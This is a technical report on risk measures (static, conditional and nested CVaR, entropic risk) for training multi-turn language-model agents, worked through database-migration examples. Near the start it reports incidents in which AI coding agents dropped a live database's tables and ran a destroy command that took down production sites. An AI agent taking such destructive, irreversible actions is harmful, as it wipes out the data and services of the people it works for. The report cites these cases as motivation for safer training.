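# Static versus time-consistent risk measures for multi-turn language-model agents

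## Agent episodes, rollout groups and measures of risk

A risk measure summarises a spread of possible outcomes as a single number, with extra weight on the bad ones. Banks and insurers use risk measures to judge portfolios. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, a risk measure can replace the average reward as the quantity to maximise when rare failures matter. A static risk measure is applied once, to the whole task as seen from the start. With a time-consistent risk measure, the judgement made at the start must agree with those made partway through.

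The distinction matters in practice for language-model agents, which act on files, websites or databases through a series of messages and commands. A common training method collects outcomes only for attempts that begin at the starting prompt. Training an agent to adjust its caution partway through a task may require more than these outcomes, perhaps a second model that predicts what can still happen.

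### A database migration

Suppose a coding agent has to migrate ten database tables from an old schema (the layout of tables and fields) to a new one, which takes about thirty turns. The agent usually finishes the job, but occasionally it destroys data.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* entry, a Claude Opus 5 agent was repairing the schema of a personal project in July 2026 when it gave a migration command the address of the live database instead of a disposable one. The command dropped all 22 tables, though the developer later got most of the content back. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post for the migration tool's maker, that the tool wipes its scratch database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, so one wrong address was enough to erase the live data.

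An episode is one run of the agent on the task, from the starting prompt to the end. In each turn of an episode, the model sends a message or takes an action, and the environment replies. *ECOD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents an episode as a list of pairs, each containing the history that the agent observes at a turn and the response it generates.

The state is everything that determines what can happen next, including that history and the condition of the environment, whether or not the agent has looked at it. *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, in Tom's Hardware, described a second accident, in which Alexey Grigorev had an agent clean up duplicate cloud resources and, partway through, uploaded a file that listed the infrastructure of another live website. The agent then issued a "destroy" command, which took down both sites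 and 2.5 years of records. Amazon restored them within about a day. The upload had changed the state, and therefore what the command could destroy.

The return is the total reward of an episode, and higher is better. Suppose the migration agent earns one point for each table that arrives intact and loses thirty points if it destroys data. The return is 10 if the agent moves all ten tables without destroying data, and −20 if it moves all ten but then deletes a live one while tidying up.

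### Learning from a group of episodes

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the expected return, the objective that the usual methods share. To increase it, the training algorithm raises the probability of some actions and lowers that of others, each in proportion to an advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected.

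Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets its expectation from a critic, a trained model that predicts future return from a state. PPO's critic is a scalar critic, meaning that it predicts only the mean. Write V(s) for its prediction in state s. The basic signal for a turn is then

reward for the turn + V(next state) − V(current state).

If the critic predicts 7 before the agent runs a command and −5 afterwards, with no reward in between, the command's signal is −12. PPO usually combines the signals of several successive steps into one advantage. It also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its previous value on a single batch of episodes.

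Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. As Shen and colleagues explain, a critic for a language model has to be about as large as the model itself, and sparse rewards make it hard to train. GRPO instead samples a rollout group, that is, G episodes from the same prompt, and takes the group's mean return as the expectation. The advantage of episode i is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G)/G,

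and every action in the episode gets that same number. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's returns. PPO's clipping stays.

In one group of four episodes, the returns are 10, 10, 8 and −20. The mean is 2, so the advantages are +8, +8, +6 and −22. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 12.7, gives 0.63, 0.63, 0.47 and −1.73, which changes the size of the update but not the ranking. In the last episode the agent may have worked faultlessly for 27 turns before deleting the live table in turn 28, but all of its turns get −22. In the third episode two tables never arrived, yet the turns in which they went missing get +6. Over many groups such errors tend to cancel, because sound actions also occur in good episodes and careless ones in bad episodes.

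Groups this small occur in practice. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang et al., 2025) trains a Minecraft-playing agent with groups of four and assigns each episode's final outcome to every response in that episode.

All four returns in the example are draws from the prompt-level return distribution, the distribution of returns over episodes that start at the prompt. But the group contains only one continuation from, say, turn 15 of the disastrous episode. It therefore gives only one draw from the conditional return distribution at that state, the distribution of returns over continuations from it.

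### Conditional value at risk

Suppose the agent runs the migration ten times, with returns of 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 4 and −20. The mean is 5.8. An agent that never lost any data and got a return of 5.8 every time would score the same under an objective based on the mean.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.2 the worst fifth of the sample consists of two episodes, and their average is (4 − 20)/2 = −8. An equivalent definition, which *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) credits to Rockafellar and Uryasev, turns the calculation into a search for a threshold:

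CVaR_α(R) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[(b − R)+] }.

Here b is a candidate cutoff for the bad tail of returns, and (b − R)+ is the shortfall below it, which equals b − R if the return R is lower than b and zero otherwise. For the ten episodes and α = 0.2, the search goes like this.

| Threshold b | Average shortfall | b − 5 × average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −10 |
| 4 | 2.4 | −8 |
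| 8 | 3.2 | −8 |
| 9 | 3.6 | −9 |

The maximum is −8, as it should be, and any threshold from 4 to 8 attains it, because each separates the two worst episodes from the rest. The formula also works when the tail is not a whole number of episodes. At α = 0.25 the tail holds 2.5 episodes, and b = 8 gives 8 − 4 × 3.2 = −4.8, which is the average of −20, 4 and 8 with the 8 given half weight.

The formula is useful for training because, once b is fixed, only an ordinary average remains. The hedging study used this directly for its static benchmark. It simulated a batch of episodes, added up the costs of each, and adjusted the threshold and the agent's parameters together. It worked with losses, so the bad tail is at the top, and its α is the fraction of outcomes outside the tail. A 95 per cent CVaR of losses under that convention corresponds to α = 0.05 here. In this report, CVaR is the mean at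 α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α shrinks towards zero.

### The entropic risk measure

CVaR ignores differences among outcomes above its threshold. The entropic risk measure uses all of them, but unequally:

ERM_β(R) = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βR)], with β > 0.

The exponential grows quickly as the return falls, so bad episodes dominate the average. The logarithm then converts this average back into units of return. With β = 0.1, the measure is −1.17 for the ten episodes, between the CVaR of −8 and the mean of 5.8. The one disastrous episode supplies about two thirds of the sum inside the logarithm. The measure approaches the mean as β approaches zero. At β = 1 it is −17.7, close to the worst return in the sample.

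Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, derive the formula from an exponential utility function. Under this function, ERM is the guaranteed payment with the same expected utility as the gamble. They also warn that authors use different sign conventions for β, so a positive β means caution in some papers but not in others.

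The degree of caution under the entropic risk measure also depends on the scale of the rewards. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) counts this among the measure's main drawbacks. If every reward in the migration task is multiplied by ten, CVaR goes from −8 to −80, but the entropic value at β = 0.1 goes from −1.17 to about −177. Rescaling the rewards without rescaling β therefore changes the attitude to risk.

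### Static, conditional and nested risk

CVaR and the entropic measure both take a distribution and return a number, so in a task with many turns we have to specify which distribution to use. Let s₀ be the state at the prompt, sₜ the state after turn t, rₜ the reward for turn t, T the last turn, and ρ the chosen risk measure.

A static risk measure applies ρ once, to the prompt-level return distribution:

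static risk = ρ(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | s₀).

Conditional risk applies ρ afresh at each state, to the distribution of the rewards still to come:

conditional risk at sₜ = ρ(rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T | sₜ).

A nested risk measure works backwards from the end. It sets V_T = 0, and then for each earlier turn

Vₜ(sₜ) = ρ(rₜ₊₁ + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ).

The value Vₜ is the state's risk-to-go, a single number for each state. At every turn, ρ applies to the next reward plus the next state's risk-to-go, not to the full distribution of final returns.

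A two-step version of the migration shows the difference. The first fifteen turns form one step and the remaining turns form the second, which yields all the reward. After the first step, the database has a 0.9 probability of being clean and a 0.1 probability of being tangled, with half-moved tables and broken references. From the clean state, the agent's return is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. From the tangled state, returns of 10 and −20 are equally likely.

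| | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Entropic, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, clean state | 7 | −5 | −0.68 |
| Conditional, tangled state | −5 | −20 | −13.55 |
| Static, at the prompt | 5.8 | −11 | −3.01 |
| Nested, at the prompt | 5.8 | −12.5 | −3.01 |

For the static CVaR, 14 per cent of all episodes end at −20. The worst fifth contains that 14 per cent and another 6 per cent at 10, which averages to −11. The nested CVaR starts from the two conditional values, −5 and −20. The worst fifth of these is half tangled and half clean, and averages −12.5. The nested figure is lower because it averages the worst fifth of values that are already tail averages.

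The names for these measures vary. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, call the static use of CVaR "precommitted" and the conditional use "fixed". Other authors write "iterated" or "recursive" for nested. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning papers often use "dynamic" to mean nested, although a dynamic risk measure is strictly any sequence of risk measures over time, and such a sequence need not be time-consistent.

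### Time consistency

Suppose two plans earn the same rewards up to some turn, and in every state that can follow, the first plan is no riskier than the second. Time consistency requires that the first plan also be no riskier now. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, state this condition formally, in terms of costs. *Ergodic Risk Measures* offers a looser test, under which consistency fails if new information can change the agent's mind about which of two things is riskier.

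Nested measures are time-consistent by construction. If one plan has at least as high a risk-to-go as another in every next state, applying ρ to those values cannot reverse the order, provided that ρ never rates a uniformly better outcome as worse. Conversely, Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, restate a theorem that every time-consistent measure meeting a few mild conditions must have the nested form. CVaR applied anew at each state does not have this form, and the plan it ranks above another at the prompt can rank below it at a later state. Gagne and Dayan class precommitted CVaR as time-consistent in a different sense, because an agent that keeps evaluating risk from the prompt never revises its plan.

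In the table, the entropic measure gives −3.01 both ways because its static and nested formulas are equivalent when rewards are undiscounted, as they usually are for language models. The nested formula contains exp(−βVₜ₊₁). Since Vₜ₊₁ is itself −(1/β) times a logarithm, the exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves the average of exp(−β × remaining return) from the next state. Averaging those averages gives the average over whole episodes, as in the static formula. With discounting, the two versions differ, and Bahrami and colleagues, who study that case, treat them as separate objectives.

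*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) proves that, under technical conditions and with at least two periods, a time-consistent risk measure whose initial value depends only on the distribution of the final outcome must be entropic, with the mean as a special case. Someone who wants CVaR therefore has to choose between a version that depends only on the prompt-level return distribution and one that is time-consistent.

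### Distributional critics

In the small migration example, a perfect scalar critic outputs 7 for the clean state and −5 for the tangled one. A distributional critic predicts the conditional return distribution, for example as a list of quantiles. With ten evenly spaced quantiles, the clean state's list is one −20 and nine 10s, and the tangled state's list is five −20s and five 10s. Averaging the two lowest entries gives the conditional CVaR at α = 0.2, which is −5 for the clean state and −20 for the tangled one. With only four evenly spaced quantiles, the clean state's list would be 10, 10, 10, 10, which omits the one-in-ten disaster.

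GRPO trains neither kind of critic. It samples a handful of whole-episode returns per prompt, and the candidate objectives are static CVaR, conditional CVaR, nested CVaR and the entropic measure. Which of these can one train from returns sampled at the prompt?

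## Choosing between whole-episode and turn-by-turn risk aversion

The objectives require different data and favour different behaviour. Static and nested CVaR can favour opposite actions in the same state, even at the same level α.

### A reversal at a locked table

In a simplified version of the migration, a finished job returns 1 and a ruined one returns 0. Half of all episodes go smoothly and return 1. In the other half, the agent finds that another process has locked one of the tables. It can force the migration, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise ruins the job, or it can hand back partial work for a return of 0.6. Here α = 0.2.

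An agent that plans to force the lock ruins 5 per cent of all episodes. The worst fifth then consists of 5 per cent at 0 and 15 per cent at 1, so the static CVaR is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. If the agent plans to hand back partial work, the worst fifth is all at 0.6, so the static CVaR is 0.6 and forcing is better when evaluated from the prompt.

Suppose the agent has reached the locked table and recomputes CVaR, with the same α, over the outcomes that are still possible. Under forcing, the worst fifth of continuations is half failures and half successes, which gives 0.5. Handing back still gives 0.6, so it is now the better option. The preference has changed even though the original plan already covered this state.

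| | Force the lock | Hand back partial work |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, at the prompt | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Static CVaR, at the prompt | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Conditional CVaR, at the locked table | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Nested CVaR, at the prompt | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The preference flips because reassessing the plan at the locked table with α = 0.2 is stricter than the static calculation is in that state. The worst fifth of all episodes falls within the half that reaches the lock and makes up two fifths of that half, so the static plan's effective level there is 0.4. At α = 0.4, forcing gives (0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1)/0.4 = 0.75, and handing back still gives 0.6.

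Other risk measures produce the same kind of reversal. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) describes a process that moves up or down twice, under two possible models. The probability of moving up is 0.4 each time in one model and 0.6 each time in the other. The risk of a cost is the higher of its averages under the two models. A gamble costs 100 if the two moves differ and nothing if they match. Both models give a 48 per cent chance that the moves differ, so the risk at the start is 48. After the first move, whichever way it went, one model gives a 60 per cent chance that the second will differ, so the risk is 60. A certain cost of 50 is therefore riskier than the gamble at the start but safer after the first move.

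### Where static CVaR makes an agent careful

Under static CVaR, the effective level changes from state to state. It is the share of a state's continuations that end up in the bad tail of all episodes, which can be as low as zero or as high as one.

In the threshold formula for CVaR, once the threshold b is fixed, the objective depends on the agent's behaviour only through the average shortfall, E[(b − R)+]. If every continuation from a state leaves R above b, the shortfall is zero whatever the agent does, so all its actions are equally good under static CVaR. If every continuation leaves R below b, the shortfall is b − R, so minimising its average is the same as maximising the mean return, and the agent is risk-neutral. The agent has reason to be cautious only in states from which R can end up on either side of b.

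Suppose the earlier scoring applies, with one point per table and a thirty-point penalty for lost data, and the threshold is 8. Nine tables have arrived, and a verified backup has ruled out data loss. The return will be 9 or 10, both above the threshold, so careful work on the last table gains nothing under static CVaR. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, shows that several policies can share the optimal static CVaR, and addresses this problem with an algorithm that picks the one with the highest expected return among them.

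The remedy does not help on the other side of the threshold. Suppose the agent has already destroyed data and its return is −20. It can stop, or attempt a repair that raises the return to −8 with probability 0.6 and lowers it to −35 otherwise. The repair's mean return is −18.8, which is better than −20, so an agent with a static CVaR objective attempts it. An agent that recomputed CVaR from this point at α = 0.2 would compare −35 with −20 and stop. The data's owner would probably also prefer the agent to stop.

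Static CVaR requires the agent to track a running threshold, b minus the reward already earned, because its choice of action depends on which side of the threshold the episode is heading for. Nested CVaR does not require this record because it depends only on the next states and their risk-to-go.

### Compounding over turns

Nested CVaR can give all its weight to a very unlikely event. For example, a task might have a 0.2 chance of a mishap at each turn and fail only if every turn goes wrong. If all the earlier turns have gone wrong before the last turn, the worst fifth of next states is failure, so the risk-to-go is 0. One turn earlier, the worst fifth of next states is that state, so the risk-to-go is again 0. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so the risk-to-go at the prompt is also 0.

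The nested CVaR of this task is therefore 0, the same as for an agent that always fails. The probability of failure over n turns is 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.008 for three turns and about 10⁻²¹ for thirty. The static CVaR is 0.96 for three turns and practically 1 for thirty.

The compounding can be understood by imagining an opponent who changes the probabilities. CVaR at level α is the lowest mean this opponent can produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α while keeping the total probability at one. At α = 0.2, the opponent can make an episode at most five times as likely under static CVaR, but under nested CVaR can apply a new factor of up to five at every turn. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, connect nested risk measures to this kind of robust planning.

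Nesting does not always make an agent more cautious. Iancu and colleagues found the belief that it does among practitioners and in the literature, and disproved it with a two-step example. In a version for the migration agent, the first step leads to certain failure in 10 per cent of episodes. In the remaining episodes, the agent still has a 10 per cent chance of failing.

The total probability of failure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The worst fifth of episodes consists of the 19 per cent of all episodes that fail and another 1 per cent that succeed, so the static CVaR is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. For the nested version, the conditional CVaR is 0 in the doomed state and 0.5 in the other state. The worst fifth of first steps is half doomed and half not, so the nested CVaR is 0.25, which is five times as favourable as the static value.

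The opponent's limits explain why. Under static CVaR, the opponent multiplies the probability of nearly every failure by five. Under nested CVaR, the opponent first makes the doomed state five times as likely, which raises it to half of all episodes and cuts the healthy state from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, a factor of 0.56. The second step can multiply failures in the healthy state by five, but overall they become only 2.8 times as likely because the first step made that state less likely.

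### Bounds between the two

Iancu and colleagues also worked out which turn-by-turn measures do stay on one side of a static one. They write in terms of costs, so their upper bounds are the more cautious measures, and here they correspond to lower values. If CVaR applies at one step and the plain mean at the other, the result is never more cautious than static CVaR. If CVaR applies at the first step and the worst case at the last, the result is never less cautious. The order matters in the second rule, because a worst case at the first step followed by CVaR at the last can fall on either side. The two examples give these values at α = 0.2:

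| First step, second step | Forcing the locked table | One episode in ten doomed |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, mean | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Mean, CVaR | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Static CVaR of the whole | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| CVaR, CVaR (nested) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| CVaR, worst case | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the bounds is wide, but changing the levels can narrow it. Nested CVaR with levels α₁, …, α_T over T steps never exceeds static CVaR at level α if the product α₁ × … × α_T is at least α. If the product is smaller, the nested risk of a non-negative cost can be up to α/(α₁ × … × α_T) times the static risk. With the same α at every turn, that factor is (1/α)ᵀ⁻¹. At α = 0.2, it is 5 for two turns and about 2 × 10²⁰ for thirty. The chain of thirty mishaps reaches the thirty-turn factor if failure has a cost of 1 and success has a cost of 0.

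So a designer could start from a static level and divide it among the turns. For two steps, a level of √0.2 ≈ 0.447 at each step meets the condition exactly. At that level, forcing the lock is worth 0.78 both at the prompt and at the locked table, while handing back is worth 0.6, so the agent chooses to force the lock at both points and no longer reverses its choice.

For thirty turns, the per-turn level that matches static CVaR at 0.2 is 0.948. If all the danger sits in one turn with a 10 per cent chance of failure, CVaR at 0.948 gives 0.89, close to the mean of 0.9, while static CVaR at 0.2 gives 0.5. A level mild enough for danger that builds up over thirty turns is therefore almost risk-neutral about danger concentrated in one. The designer can set a different level for each turn, but only with some idea of where the danger lies.

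Guaranteeing the opposite, that a nested measure is never less cautious than static CVaR, has an even greater drawback. Iancu and colleagues give the least cautious coherent nested measure that meets this guarantee. (A coherent measure scales with the stakes and never penalises diversification.) It uses level α at the prompt, but in any state the agent reaches with probability 1 − α or less, it depends only on the worst possible outcome. At α = 0.2, this applies to every state with a probability of up to 0.8. Transcripts of language-model agents soon diverge, so after a turn or two it applies to practically every state, and the guarantee amounts to worst-case planning.

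### The length of a step

A static measure uses only the final return, so its value doesn't depend on how an episode is divided into steps, but the value of a nested measure can. Suppose a job returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and it fails only after two independent mishaps in a row, each with probability 0.2. The probability of failure is then 0.04. If both mishaps happen within a single step, CVaR at α = 0.2 is (0.2 − 0.04)/0.2 = 0.8. If one step ends between them, the nested CVaR is 0.

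Extra steps have no effect if no uncertainty resolves at them, since the CVaR of a certain outcome is that outcome. But a language model samples its output token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), so a token-level measure can have thousands of steps at which uncertainty does resolve. With 200 tokens in each of thirty turns, there are 6,000 steps, and keeping the product of the CVaR levels at 0.2 would require a level of about 0.9997 per token.

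The designer must also decide which randomness within a step counts as risk. Each turn has two sources of randomness, the model's sampled action and the environment's reply. Suppose the model samples a destructive command, with return 0, one time in ten and a harmless one, with return 1, otherwise, and the environment responds predictably to both. If the risk measure covers everything between one state and the next, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.5. If the calculation averages over the model's actions and applies CVaR only to the replies, the value is 0.9, the same as with no risk aversion. Bäuerle and Glauner's model avoids this choice because the controller picks a definite action and only the environment is random. An agent that samples its commands can cause an accident by sampling a harmful one, so a measure meant to prevent accidents should cover the sampling too.

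*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ra-DPO, a token-level method for language models. It extends direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses by making the one people preferred more likely, relative to a fixed reference model. Ra-DPO's nested formula averages over the next token and applies a risk measure to the value of the text that follows.

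The text so far and the chosen token completely determine the next context, so the risk measure receives a single certain value and returns it unchanged. Taken literally, the nested formula therefore reduces to ordinary expected return.

The risk measure does have an effect in the training loss, where it acts on other randomness. At each position in a response, the loss considers the tokens z that the reference model might produce next. It applies the risk measure Φ to a log-probability ratio and adds up the results:

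Σₜ Φ( log [ π_ref(z | context at t) / π_θ(z | context at t) ] ), with z drawn from π_ref.

Here π_ref is the reference model and π_θ the model being trained. The ratio is large for tokens that the trained model has become much less likely to produce. If Φ were the mean, each term would be a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one model has moved from another. With CVaR or the entropic measure as Φ, the term is sensitive to the tail of that drift. The term does not measure whether a response caused harm or completed a task. The risk also does not compound, because the loss adds separate one-step risks along a recorded response without feeding one result of Φ into the next.

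Zhang and colleagues used Ra-DPO to train GPT-2 Large on film reviews and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on dialogues with an assistant. Ra-DPO generally kept the models closer to the reference than TDPO did, a token-level method without the risk measure, and was about as good or better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues caution that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity, since it was built to limit drift, and suggest combining it with methods that model a separate cost. The results are evidence that a tail-sensitive penalty on drift is practical, but not that nested risk aversion makes a model's actions safer.

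Unlike a token, an agent's message does not fix the next state, because the environment has yet to reply. A turn-level nested measure therefore has uncertainty to act on even when it leaves out the model's own sampling. For this reason, and because it limits compounding, the turn is a better step than the token.

### The case for each objective

An operator can state a static objective in one sentence and check it directly. To estimate CVaR at α = 0.2, the operator runs the agent a thousand times from the prompt and averages the worst 200 returns. Iancu and colleagues list similar advantages in finance, where a single measure is easy to specify and calibrate from data. A nested measure requires a choice of risk measure at every future step. Even if every step uses the same CVaR, the composite measure has no simple relation to that CVaR. Managers who spoke to the researchers also suspected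 the composite would be too conservative.

The operator's check is, however, sensitive to outliers. Shapiro and Li (2026) prove in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that an arbitrarily small share of sufficiently extreme outcomes can move CVaR by any amount. In the migration task, the penalty limits how extreme a return can be, but a few wrongly scored episodes could still distort the estimate. Nested CVaR has the same weakness at every step.

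The main argument for nesting is that its plans remain optimal when reassessed partway through a task. This matters when an agent replans, a person reviews its next command, or a new session takes over unfinished work. If a new agent starts with the locked table as its prompt, the static CVaR of forcing is 0.5 instead of 0.75. The action recommended under static CVaR therefore depends on where someone decides the episode began, whereas the action recommended under nested CVaR does not, provided the turns stay the same.

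Nesting also simplifies planning. Shapiro and Li credit Andrzej Ruszczyński with extending nested risk measures to Markov decision processes in 2010. He used what he called Markov risk measures, whose assessment at each step may depend on the current state but not on how the agent got there. One can then work backwards from the end and choose the best action in each state, as in ordinary planning. Bäuerle and Glauner prove that, for a broad class of risk measures and under certain continuity and compactness conditions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. With static CVaR, this backward calculation works only if the state also includes the running threshold.

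A nested objective still does not guarantee good behaviour in every state. Shapiro and Li note that a policy that is optimal at the start may not stay optimal if the risk measure is not strictly monotone, meaning that some improvements leave its value unchanged. CVaR is one such measure. If the agent hands back partial work at the locked table, the nested value at the prompt is 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 even if the agent does sloppy work in all the smooth episodes and their return falls from 1 to 0.6. Choosing the best action separately in each state prevents this, but optimising only the value at the prompt does not.

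A designer may want to keep a static objective and still have a plan that survives reassessment. Shapiro and Li recall that no nested measure built from coherent, law-invariant parts (law-invariant measures depend only on the distribution of outcomes) equals static CVaR. In their paper, dated November 2026, they start with a policy and construct risk measures under which it is time-consistent, rather than starting with a risk measure and looking for a policy.

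The construction assumes that, for each alternative policy and each state, the given policy's cost is no higher than the alternative's on some set of outcomes with positive probability. On these sets, Shapiro and Li measure how much a policy's cost exceeds the given policy's, and they define the policy's risk as the largest result over all the alternatives. Under this measure, the given policy has zero risk in every state, and no other policy has less.

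The method can approve either plan for the locked table, because each is time-consistent under its own measure. Here, cost is 1 minus the return. If forcing is the given policy, the comparison with handing back uses the 90 per cent of cases in which the lock gives way, and the cost of handing back is 0.4 higher. If handing back is the given policy, the comparison uses the other 10 per cent, and the cost of forcing is 0.6 higher. Shapiro and Li point out that their measures depend on the policy and are not law-invariant, so two plans with the same distribution of outcomes can receive different values.

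Time consistency alone therefore cannot determine what the agent should do at the locked table, but it may help to ask who bears the loss. A company that runs thousands of migrations on its own databases can absorb individual failures, so improving the worst fifth of all episodes is a sensible goal. If every locked table belongs to a different customer, each of those customers faces a one-in-ten chance of a ruined job and isn't compensated by episodes that go smoothly for others.

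## What returns sampled from the starting prompt can and cannot show

The returns in a rollout group are enough to estimate static CVaR and the entropic measure but not nested CVaR, because two agents with the same distribution of returns from the starting prompt can have different nested CVaRs.

### Two agents with the same returns

Two agents carry out the same database migration, which returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The single-command agent prepares everything and then switches the database over in the last turn. The switch fails in one episode in ten, and nothing earlier in the episode helps predict the failure. The table-by-table agent moves one table at a time. In half of its episodes, it finds midway that another process is writing to the database, and from this contested state the migration fails with probability 0.2. In the other half, it always succeeds.

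Both agents fail in 10 per cent of episodes. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of episodes is half failures and half successes, so static CVaR is 0.5 for both.

The nested CVaR values here treat each episode as two steps, split at the midpoint, and a different split could change them. At the midpoint, the single-command agent always has a 10 per cent chance of failing, so its conditional CVaR there is always 0.5, and its nested CVaR at the prompt is also 0.5. For the table-by-table agent, the worst fifth of continuations from the contested state are all failures, so its conditional CVaR there is 0. Half of all episodes reach that state, so it fills the worst fifth of midpoint states, and the nested CVaR at the prompt is also 0.

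A rollout group from either agent is a set of independent draws that equal 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Any quantity calculated from those draws, whether their mean, their minimum or the output of a neural network, has the same distribution for both agents. Sampling a million episodes instead of eight only gives a more precise estimate of the 10 per cent failure rate the agents share.

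*RA-PbRL* (2024), which studies risk-averse learning from people's preferences between whole episodes, gives a similar example of two policies with the same distribution of returns, and therefore the same static CVaR, but different nested CVaRs. People who compare only the returns would have no reason to prefer either policy.

The two agents belong to a larger family. Keep the overall failure rate at 10 per cent, and vary the share of episodes that pass through a dangerous state at the midpoint:

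| Share of episodes in the dangerous state | Chance of failure there | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The nested value can also be higher than the static one, as it was when one episode in ten was doomed from the first step, so correcting the static value cannot recover the nested one.

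### The entropic exception

With β = 1, the static entropic value of both agents is −log(0.9e⁻¹ + 0.1) ≈ 0.841, and the nested calculation gives the same number. At the midpoint, the single-command agent's value is 0.841, while the table-by-table agent's value is 0.705 in the contested state and 1 otherwise. Combining the table-by-table agent's two values gives −log(0.5e^(−0.705) + 0.5e⁻¹) ≈ 0.841.

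Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that no other kind of measure has this property, given some conditions. Translated into returns, they are:

- The value at the start depends only on the distribution of the final outcome.
- The measure is time-consistent, so replacing the final outcome with its value at a later date leaves the value at the start unchanged.
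- Adding a known amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the value.
- A uniformly better outcome never has a lower value, and a certain zero has value zero.
- Any possible loss, however unlikely, lowers the value of an otherwise certain zero.

Static CVaR meets all of these conditions except time consistency, and nested CVaR meets all except the first. A measure that meets all five must be entropic, with the same β at every step. The entropic family includes the mean and the worst case as limits, and its members with negative β seek risk. If the measure must also be coherent, and so scale with the stakes, only the mean and the worst case are left. Anyone who wants all five conditions and a degree of caution between those two extremes therefore has to accept the entropic measure's sensitivity to the scale of the rewards.

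Kupper and Schachermayer assumed an infinite sequence of periods. In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre prove that two periods are enough, and their argument is easier to follow.

The argument starts with a gamble whose outcome is independent of everything that happens in the first period. Its value after that period must be the same whatever happened. If it were higher after one event than after another, equally likely event, one could define two payoffs. One is the gamble's outcome if the first event happens and a fixed amount otherwise, and the other is the same but with the second event. The two payoffs have the same distribution, so they must have the same value at the start. But time consistency would give them different values if the fixed amount were chosen suitably.

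Under a time-consistent risk measure, replacing each branch of an episode with a guaranteed return equal to the branch's value leaves the value of the whole episode unchanged. CVaR does not meet this requirement. For the table-by-table agent, the guaranteed returns would be 0 for the contested state and 1 for the other. An even chance of 0 or 1 has a CVaR of 0, whereas the original distribution has a CVaR of 0.5. With the entropic measure, the guaranteed returns are 0.705 and 1, and the episode's value stays at 0.841.

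A classical theorem by Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti covers measures that allow this replacement. Apart from the worst case, they all have the form

value = u⁻¹(E[u(R)]),

where u is an increasing function. The measure averages u over the outcomes and converts the result back into units of return. The condition on adding a known amount then determines u. Only a linear or exponential u lets a shift of m in every outcome pass through the average and come out as a shift of m in the value.

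Kupper and Schachermayer's proof uses coin tosses for tiny stakes. They find the β at which the entropic measure gives such a toss the same value as the given measure. They then approximate any outcome by a long series of tosses stopped at a suitable time, so the values the given measure assigns to very small gambles determine the value it assigns to every large one.

Both proofs assume fresh, continuous randomness in each period, so that one can construct any gamble they require. The theorem therefore applies to rules that assign a value to every gamble. Static and nested CVaR can still agree on a particular task, as they do for the single-command agent.

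### Relaxing the conditions

When Kupper and Schachermayer drop the condition on adding a known amount, they obtain u⁻¹(E[u(R)]) for any continuous, strictly increasing u, again under some technical conditions. These measures are time-consistent as valuations of the total return, but they do not generally separate the reward already earned from the reward still to come, so an agent that uses one must keep track of what it has earned. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in continuous time, where u can also change with time.

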